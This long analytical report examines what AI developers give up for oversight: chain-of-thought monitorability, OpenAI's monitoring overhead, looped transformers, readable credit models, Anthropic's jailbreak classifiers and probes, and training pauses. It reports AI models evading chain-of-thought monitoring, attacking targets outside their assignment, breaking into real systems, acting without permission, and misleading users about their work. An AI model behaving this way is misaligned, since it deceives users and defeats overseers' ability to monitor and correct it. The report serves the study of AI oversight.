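In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning than with actions and answers alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But the results were very poor on a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

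To find out how model size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which determines how much it writes, and compared monitorability between models with the same average score on three standard tests. Developers could often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort that was about as capable and easier to monitor, probably because a larger network can do more of its reasoning in its activations before it writes anything.

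An example with invented numbers shows what this costs, again at about two operations per parameter for each token:

| | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations per answer | 200 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Score | 70% | 70% |
| Tokens per second | 100 | 300 |
| Time per answer | 10 seconds | 33 seconds |

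The small model needs twice as much inference compute as the large model to do equally well. If an answer from the large model costs one cent and the developer sells ten billion answers a year, the tax is $100m a year. However, the developer could instead spend the extra money on letting the large model reason for 2,000 tokens. If that raised its score to 73%, the tax would be three points of performance at equal compute.

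OpenAI uses the term for both costs. It calls the loss of capability small, but its comparison leaves out waiting time, which more than triples in the example. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The experiment measures a tax that OpenAI could accept. OpenAI wrote that "it may become necessary to pay such a tax" as models improve and the stakes rise. That statement does not commit it to replacing its flagship with a smaller model that takes longer to respond.

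A less compute-intensive option is to ask the model follow-up questions about its answer and monitor the reasoning it then writes. In preliminary tests, this improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned very little. The developer needs extra compute only for the answers it investigates. If a follow-up uses as much compute as the original answer and the developer investigates 1% of answers, total compute rises by 1%, though the developer still has to know which answers to investigate.

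### What monitoring costs

OpenAI does spend substantial compute to use the reasoning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference it monitors. Small detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and available reasoning.

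The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended it to all inference with tools in August 2026 and to customers' use of tools in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers to a "significant compute cost" for this extension. If a developer spends $1bn a year on such inference, a 20% overhead adds $200m.

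Only part of this is an interpretability tax, because the same system would have to check actions and activations even if the reasoning were unreadable. OpenAI also expanded the system after a serious incident and when it had reason to think Astra was unusually dangerous. Still, the 20% shows that a leading developer will accept that much overhead for oversight that leaves the model's performance unchanged.

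### Astra's shorter reasoning

Early in 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, and a monitor that saw everything, including actions, also generally did worse. Monitors that saw only the actions did better than before, partly because Astra's answers acknowledged some influences more openly.

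Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought and leaving them empty more often. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions.

This complicates the profit argument, because shorter reasoning improves the product. If a new model needs 500 tokens for a problem that took its predecessor 1,500, the developer saves two thirds of the reasoning cost and the customer gets an answer sooner. Restoring the old length would triple the cost of reasoning, and padding would not help the monitor. The monitorability tax rises as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

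Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI mentions tests by the British AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a mode with reasoning switched off. This may lose it a little revenue, since some customers would probably pay for faster answers, but OpenAI gives no estimate of the loss and doesn't say it is forgoing the revenue to keep its models monitorable.

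Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. When a user specified the form or content of the reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers this undesirable because it makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The company is still investigating the cause but is "fairly confident" that it did not involve significant direct grading of the chain of thought.

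OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing mainly its better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor that raised these flags relied on the chain of thought, so less informative reasoning could explain some of the improvement. Tests that measure actions are better evidence. On very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. This result is also somewhat uncertain, because Astra often mentions that it may be in a test.

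OpenAI's commitment for the future leaves it a lot of discretion. The company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit. It adds that monitoring could rely on activations or models' confessions instead of the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

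OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a further decrease in monitorability. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The decrease may be within OpenAI's limit, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the limit. So far, OpenAI has spent compute on monitoring but has not visibly held back a more capable model just to keep its reasoning readable.

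In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months. Apollo will assess, among others, the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

### The cost of refusing hidden reasoning

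A developer can also save compute by letting the model do some of its reasoning without writing it down. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, feeds the output of a block of layers back into that block several times before producing a token. Kahn reports that OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra. Each pass can advance the reasoning, but the intermediate results are lists of numbers that people can't read.

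Looping saves memory because all the passes share one set of weights. Whether it saves compute depends on what the passes replace. In a network with 60 layers that loops over 12 of them, an extra pass through those 12 takes a fifth of the compute needed to run the whole network and write another token. If one pass could replace one written token, that step would take 80% less compute.

A hidden pass can also carry more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits. A model probably uses only a fraction of that space, but it doesn't have to compress every intermediate result into a single token.

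Kahn writes that studies have found looped transformers matching ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but does not name the studies. If the range is right, a developer who refused the method entirely would need two to ten times the compute for the same performance. For inference, this would multiply the cost of every answer. If the same saving applied to training, refusing the method would delay a developer by about five to 17 months, assuming compute grows fivefold a year, which is longer than most leads developers have over each other.

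Looping only part of a model saves less compute. If looping halved the compute used by a part that accounts for 40% of the total, the total would fall by 20%, and a developer who refused it would use 1.25 times as much. OpenAI has not published the corresponding figure for Astra. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. If more looping would have made Astra cheaper or better, OpenAI has given up that gain, but nobody outside the company can tell how large it is.

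Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Looping could still contribute to the shorter chains of thought, since it lets a model do more computation before producing each token.

Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, replied to Pachocki that other developers might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

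In April 2026, OpenAI supplied part of what a standard would need by releasing datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other developers could report their own results. But outsiders often can't run these evaluations on commercial models because they don't have the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic offers several display settings, and some of its recent models leave the reasoning out by default. Google displays its models' thinking in a developer console.

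Developers have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors can train their own models on it. Hiding it also limits what developers can earn from keeping it readable, because a bank or hospital that receives only a summary can't audit the original. Most of the benefit then goes to the developer's own safety team. A common standard would at least stop rivals from gaining an advantage through hidden reasoning, but every developer that followed it would still pay for the extra compute.

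## Lenders that must explain their decisions

US law requires consumer lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, a common rule of the kind that AI developers lack. Each lender decides whether to do that with a readable model or an opaque one. Researchers have found that readable credit models are often only slightly less accurate than opaque ones, but lenders can usually comply without them.

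A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as past late payments, to estimate the probability of default, or failure to repay. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is below a set limit. Traditional models add up points for a few facts, so anyone with the table of points can check a score by hand. Many newer models are boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost is a popular program for building them. A person can follow one small tree, but a boosted model can contain hundreds, which is too many to follow at once.

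### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. But in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) note that US law has not generally set a minimum level of transparency for the model itself. Lenders can therefore use an opaque model if they can reliably work out why an applicant scored badly.

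In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew other documents at the same time, many of which interpreted the Act or Regulation B, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* (2026). The Bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the main change that Consumer Finance Monitor describes restricts lending programmes for particular groups and does not concern refusals. The duty to give reasons remains because it is in the Act itself, but lenders now have less official advice on which reasons are good enough.

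The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to document them, allow for human oversight and make them transparent enough for a lender to interpret the output. This transparency requirement also concerns outputs, so an opaque model with good explanations might meet it. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.

### A readable model for home loans

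In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, held a public competition for explainable credit models. The data described applicants for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. Entrants had to predict who would repay, and to explain both the model as a whole and its individual decisions.

In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) sorted the 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups. For each group, their model looks up points in a table, adds them and converts the total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities. One of the facts is an external risk estimate, which is higher for safer applicants. A value of 63 or less adds 1.799 points, and a value above 80 subtracts 1.094. The researchers also constrained the model so that, for several facts,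 a better value can never raise the predicted risk.

The reasons for a refusal can be read from the points each group contributes. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the two largest contributions came from past delinquency, with 1.973 points, and the age of the applicant's accounts, with 1.947. A lender could send the applicant those two reasons without further analysis.

This model was about as accurate as neural networks and other standard methods. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because each of the 23 facts was already meaningful and the model did not have to build useful concepts from raw data. The external risk estimate is a partial exception, because an auditor can see how the model uses that number but not how someone else's system calculated it. The auditor therefore cannot trace the whole decision, even though the model itself is readable.

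The entry that scored highest in the competition's empirical evaluation was simpler still. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that it had two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model. The evaluators showed data scientists explanations and asked them to guess the model's output, a test that favours very short models.

A gap of two percentage points understates what a lender would lose by using those two rules. Lenders often need to rank applicants, for instance to charge riskier ones more, but the rules only sort them into two groups. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

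A model that gives only two scores has an AUC equal to its accuracy when defaulters and repayers are equally common, as they roughly are in FICO's data. The two rules should therefore have an AUC of about 0.72. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) also criticises the rules as unlikely to rank applicants well, and reports an AUC of around 0.80 for the model with ten groups. The interpretability tax was therefore fairly large for the two rules but almost zero for the ten-group model.

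### How large the gap is

Rudin, who worked on the model with ten groups, had the same kind of data in mind when she called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She denies that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, though people often repeat a broader version of her claim. She says that complex and simpler models often show no significant difference in performance when the data consist of naturally meaningful variables and analysts have prepared them well.

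Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person, but three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well. Entering more facts also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

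Blattner, Stark and colleagues ran a larger test for FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, with researchers at Stanford. They used the records of more than 600,000 Americans who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted serious card default or bankruptcy within two years of opening a card, which happened in about 15% of the cases with a known outcome.

| Model | Variables | AUC |
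|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Given 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, XGBoost would rank 129 pairs wrongly and logistic regression 180, or 40% more. This gap may overstate the interpretability tax, because the two models also use different numbers of variables.

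Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, gave logistic regression and XGBoost the same 518 variables from similar credit records. Logistic regression scored 0.863 and XGBoost 0.867, so most of the gap in the FinRegLab test probably comes from dropping variables rather than from adding them up in a simple way. This supports Rudin's claim about simple methods, but a weighted sum of 518 variables isn't very readable. Rudin cites research that people can handle only about seven things at once.

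Some designs between these extremes seem to lose very little. The FinRegLab test included six models from technology companies, two of which had limits that made them easier to interpret. One used only 20 variables, and the other used 192 but mostly fixed the direction in which each could move the risk. The scores are listed under code names, but five of the six models scored at least 0.863, so at least one of these two was within 0.008 of the best result.

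Outside lending, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable and opaque models on two public-policy problems, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and predicting which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. In both cases, the best readable model's overall accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best opaque model's.

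The result for houses changed under a measure closer to the actual job. Tax assessors were assumed to have time to inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the measure was the share of the model's top quarter that really were expensive. That share was 85% for the best opaque model and 78% for the best readable one, so assessors using the readable model would visit 70 more wrong houses in every 1,000 inspections. There was no such gap for students. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss this kind of interpretability tax.

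### What a gap costs in defaults

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess also report which applicants each model would approve if the lender accepted everyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. We can use their figures for a healthy economy to estimate the cost of a very simple model. The example below assumes 100,000 applicants, of whom 15,000 would default. The lender earns $300 from each customer who repays and loses $1,700 on each who defaults, so it breaks even on an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying.

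| | XGBoost | Linear model with five variables |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defaulters approved | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| Share of repayers approved | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| Defaulters approved | 8,006 | 9,474 |
| Repayers approved | 76,237 | 75,004 |
| Profit | $9.3m | $6.4m |

The simple model approves almost 1,500 more defaulters and turns away over 1,200 more good customers. Using it costs the lender about $2.9m, or 31% of its profit. Few firms would give up that much profit for a more readable model.

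However, readable models can do better than a linear model with five variables. In the same study, the five-variable model had a squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) of 0.110, and a commercial credit score alone had 0.103. Logistic regression on all 518 variables had 0.0955, which closes almost 90% of the gap between the five-variable model and XGBoost, which had 0.093. If profit fell in proportion to the increase in squared error, which is only a rough assumption, using logistic regression instead of XGBoost would cost the lender about $350,000, or 4% of its profit. A lender might accept that loss if logistic regression also reduced its legal risk and made faults easier to find.

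### When a regulator should require a simple model

A lender wants a model to predict repayment, while a regulator may also want similar approval rates across racial groups or fewer bad loans in a recession. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess ask whether a regulator whose goals differ from the lender's should ban opaque models.

They assume that the regulator cannot take in an opaque model as a whole and sees only a summary of it, which is the best linear fit of the model's scores to a few chosen variables. The regulator has two options:

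- Require a simple model that uses only a few variables. The regulator can then control every weight, but loses whatever a simple model cannot express.
- Allow an opaque model and set the weights in its summary. This corrects the part of the disagreement that the summary captures and leaves the rest.

Write f_L for the model that the lender would prefer, f_R for the one that the regulator would prefer, and x_S for the chosen variables. Allowing the opaque model is better for the regulator when

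min_β E[(f_L − f_R − x_S·β)²] < min_β E[(f_R − x_S·β)²].

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the best summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that the best simple model misses. Suppose the lender and the regulator disagree only about how much weight to give an applicant's existing credit limits. A summary that includes credit limits captures the whole disagreement, so the left side is zero and a ban would only make predictions worse. If the lender's interests differ from the regulator's in hundreds of small ways that no short summary captures, the ban may be better.

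This also affects which variables the summary should include. Most explanation tools pick the variables that most affect the model's predictions on average. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess show that a regulator does better with a targeted explanation, which uses the variables most closely related to the disagreement. If the concern is race, these include average credit limits and whether someone pays off their card each month, because both differ between racial groups. The share of accounts on which someone has ever paid late predicts default better but is less informative about the disparity.

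They tested this on credit-card data, with a regulator who wanted to reduce the difference in approval rates between minority and other applicants:

| Rule for the lender | Approval gap in percentage points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Linear model with five variables | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Opaque model, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Opaque model, targeted explanation | about 0 | 0.103 |

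The opaque model with a targeted explanation was better than the simple model for both the lender and the regulator. It predicted more accurately and almost eliminated the gap. In a second test, where the regulator worried about a recession, opaque models again did better, but the choice of explanation made little difference.

The improvement comes with more error for the lender. Under the targeted rule, the error rises more than halfway from the unrestricted model's to the five-variable model's, to about what the commercial score's would be by itself. Much of this increase presumably comes from making approvals more equal rather than from explaining decisions, so that part should not count as an interpretability tax.

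The case against simple models also depends on how simple they are. The results held with ten or twenty variables, but the researchers didn't test a carefully designed readable model like the one Chen and colleagues built. More fundamentally, a targeted explanation works only if the regulator knows what to look for. It would probably miss a fault that nobody had anticipated, such as a coding error that penalises people who recently moved house. An auditor reading a points table would be more likely to notice it.

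### What lenders use

There is little evidence on which models lenders use. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett et al., 2025) describes machine learning models as common in deciding who gets consumer credit, and FinRegLab says such models assess tens of thousands of American consumers and small-business owners each week. Neither source reports how many of those models are readable.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues report that many lenders have hesitated to adopt machine learning, or have adopted it in forms that limit much of its value, because they weren't sure they could trust the models and comply with the law. Some restrict their models so that an increase in any one variable can move the predicted risk in only one direction. These profit-seeking firms accept some interpretability tax, in the form of weaker predictions, for the sake of transparency. But the law is a large part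 of the reason, and it's hard to say how many would do the same without it.

A lender can keep an opaque model and avoid the interpretability tax if post hoc tools give accurate reasons for its decisions. The FinRegLab evaluation tested tools from seven companies and some free ones. When a tool named the variables behind a refusal, the researchers changed those variables in the applicant's favour and checked whether the predicted risk fell further than when they changed random variables, or ones closely correlated with those the tool had named. Some tools did clearly better than these comparisons, even on complex models, while others did no better than random choice. A lender using one of the weaker tools may send applicants false reasons without knowing it. The study could not test the final letters to applicants, because the data provider had hidden the names of some variables.

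Rudin objects that even good explanation tools only approximate the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten. Chen and colleagues add that a lender might refuse someone for having too many accounts even though the same model approved another person with just as many. That reason can still be true, since the two people may differ in other ways, but it doesn't tell the applicant much about what to change.

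A readable model can also cost a firm money, even if it is no less accurate. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers used a simple readable model instead. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to release a model like theirs. This probably matters more to companies that sell scores than to lenders, because a bank earns its income from loans and can show its regulator a points table without publishing it.

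### What users would give up for an explanation

If customers cared enough about explanations, lenders could recover the tax through higher prices or more business. Experiments suggest that they would not recover much. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with about 2,500 participants. People wanted AI decisions to be interpretable, particularly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions.

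In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König and colleagues (2022) asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. The participants valued explanations, but minor costs cancelled out that value. Both experiments asked about hypothetical systems, and someone whose bank has just refused them a mortgage may feel differently. Still, the results fit the earlier point that auditability would bring in extra revenue mostly in regulated markets.

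Readable models may not be easier for ordinary users to understand. Bell and colleagues asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and name its most important variable. On average, they did no better with readable models than with opaque ones, and found the readable ones more confusing. With decision trees, many named the variable at the top of the diagram even when it wasn't the most important. But participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and some misunderstood the question about the most important variable. A trained auditor with a week to look for faults might well benefit more from a readable model than they did.

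### Why small gaps in lending say little about language models

Credit models start from variables that people have already defined, such as the number of late payments. A language model starts from tokens and has to develop its own concepts during training, which makes its internals hard to read. A credit model can mostly skip that step. Rudin's claim explicitly depends on meaningful variables.

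Lenders also have a good readable alternative in logistic regression, which comes within 0.005 of XGBoost's AUC when both models have all the variables. Nobody has a comparable substitute for a modern language model. Training a credit model also costs so little that nearly all of the interpretability tax is lost accuracy, whereas the extra compute could be the larger part for a frontier language model.

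The explanations also differ in usefulness. "You missed three payments last year" is a useful reason for refusing a loan. An auditor who sees which words in a prompt most affected a model's answer learns much less about why the model wrote a certain piece of code or chose a certain plan.

Lenders' response to the law is more likely to apply to AI developers than their accuracy figures are. Lenders must give reasons for individual decisions, but they can do so with an opaque model and a separate explanation tool. If a law required AI developers only to explain individual outputs, they would probably buy or build such tools too, and few would redesign their models.

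## What frontier developers have given up for other safeguards

OpenAI's limit on looping seems to be the only public case of a frontier developer choosing a less efficient architecture to make a model easier to read, and nobody outside the company knows how much efficiency it gave up. But the largest developers have spent compute and time on other safeguards, and these choices give a rough idea of how large an interpretability tax they would accept.

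### Filters on Claude's inputs and outputs

The best measurements of what a developer gave up for a safeguard are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their training data comes from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version in which one classifier reads the user's message and another scores the answer token by token and can cut it off midway. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic developed them to meet commitments in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, not to comply with a law.

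The figures people usually quote match those in the paper. Inference compute rose by 23.7%, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. For a developer that spends $1bn a year on inference, the extra compute would cost $237m a year. The model would refuse 3,800 more of every million requests.

These figures describe a later version of the system than the one used in the best-known security test. In that test, the 405 people invited to attack the system spent over 3,000 hours on an early prototype that refused far more requests. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version with automated attacks. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

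A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute to about a thirtieth in three steps:

1. A single "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question. This catches attackers who tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", but it costs half as much again as the old system.
2. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one.
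3. A linear probe replaces the cheap classifier. It is a weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed, so it needs very little extra arithmetic. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion.

| System | Compute overhead (old system = 100) | Serious attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
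|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old system's overhead is 23.7%, the new one's is about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it guards.

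The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. Compared with the old system in the table, the drop is only about a third. In security testing, testers found one serious attack on the new system. If it were no better than the old one, they would have found 3.7 on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

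Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers of this general kind. The figures for the version that needs the least compute come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, which normally means scoring real conversations without changing what users see. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the system as guarding Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been blocking answers by the time they published. But the measurements alone show only the overhead Anthropic would accept by using it that way.

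The first version's overhead was close to the 20% that OpenAI devotes to its monitoring system. Cunningham and colleagues write that this first version's compute use and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic therefore seems to have seen an overhead of about a quarter as a problem to solve, even for protection against weapons of mass destruction. An interpretability tax of the same size would probably meet more resistance, because its benefits are harder to demonstrate.

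Probes came out of interpretability research, but they don't make a model auditable. A probe can flag an exchange that looks harmful without showing what any component does or why the model answered as it did. Probes weaken the profit argument because a firm can use them instead to get a useful warning from an opaque model, with about 1% more compute. Google's researchers have developed probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies that put a probe in front of a more compute-intensive classifier, and one in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

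### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up time in 2026. The table lists the main decisions.

| Decision | What the developer gave up | For how long | Risk | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Agents escaping from tests | Publicity about the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Models reaching real systems | Publicity about its own incidents |
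| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | False reports to users, acting without permission | Recent incidents at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Theft of the weights, misalignment | None that it acknowledges |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days per model | AI improving itself without human control | None that it acknowledges |

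No law required these decisions. OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the company wanted time to strengthen isolation and monitoring. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) links the pause to risks that OpenAI had found in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, so the pause probably delayed the product by only a few weeks.

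OpenAI seems to have given up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was finished and better than its predecessor at writing and long tasks. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model misled users about what it had done more often than the previous version. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) also mentions honesty among the failed tests.

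A model that lies about its work is also a bad product, so a firm interested only in profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI also kept part of its investment, because it planned to train new models from the same base. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It mainly lost the income it would have earned from selling a better model that autumn.

Anthropic announced its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake, and that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still reviewing its training environments at the end of November.

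By then Anthropic had also postponed pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If training compute grows fivefold a year, six weeks corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.2, and OpenAI's two weeks to about 1.06. Six weeks may also matter more than it used to. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

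Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that smaller research projects continued during the pretraining delay, while Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring and was moving over 100 more. These people could otherwise have worked on making models more capable. Anthropic also held back the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It planned to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

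Outsiders have little way to check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its compute to the next stage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened.

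The filing warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and help competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, so investors do not seem to have minded the delay much. The rise is poor evidence that they welcomed it, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If it lost all four months, that would correspond to a compute multiplier of about 1.7. Anthropic could still learn from the model internally, so it presumably lost less.

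### Promises that depend on rivals

While it was holding back Mythos, Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had pledged to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

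This is close to what the race models predict, in which a developer's lead limits how much it can give up for safety. It also suggests that the tax Anthropic would accept could fall to almost nothing if a rival caught up. The new policy still allows a voluntary pause, though, and Anthropic delayed pretraining nine months later. It may have thought its lead was large enough to allow the delay. OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn, which made waiting less risky.

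Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

The 14-day rule is a clearer example of how rivals affect the tax a developer will accept. Amodei wants legislation to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, which is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to investors and competition. Amodei also calls the shorter period an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so some of the difference could be ordinary caution about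 a new rule.

### Laws, auditors and insurers

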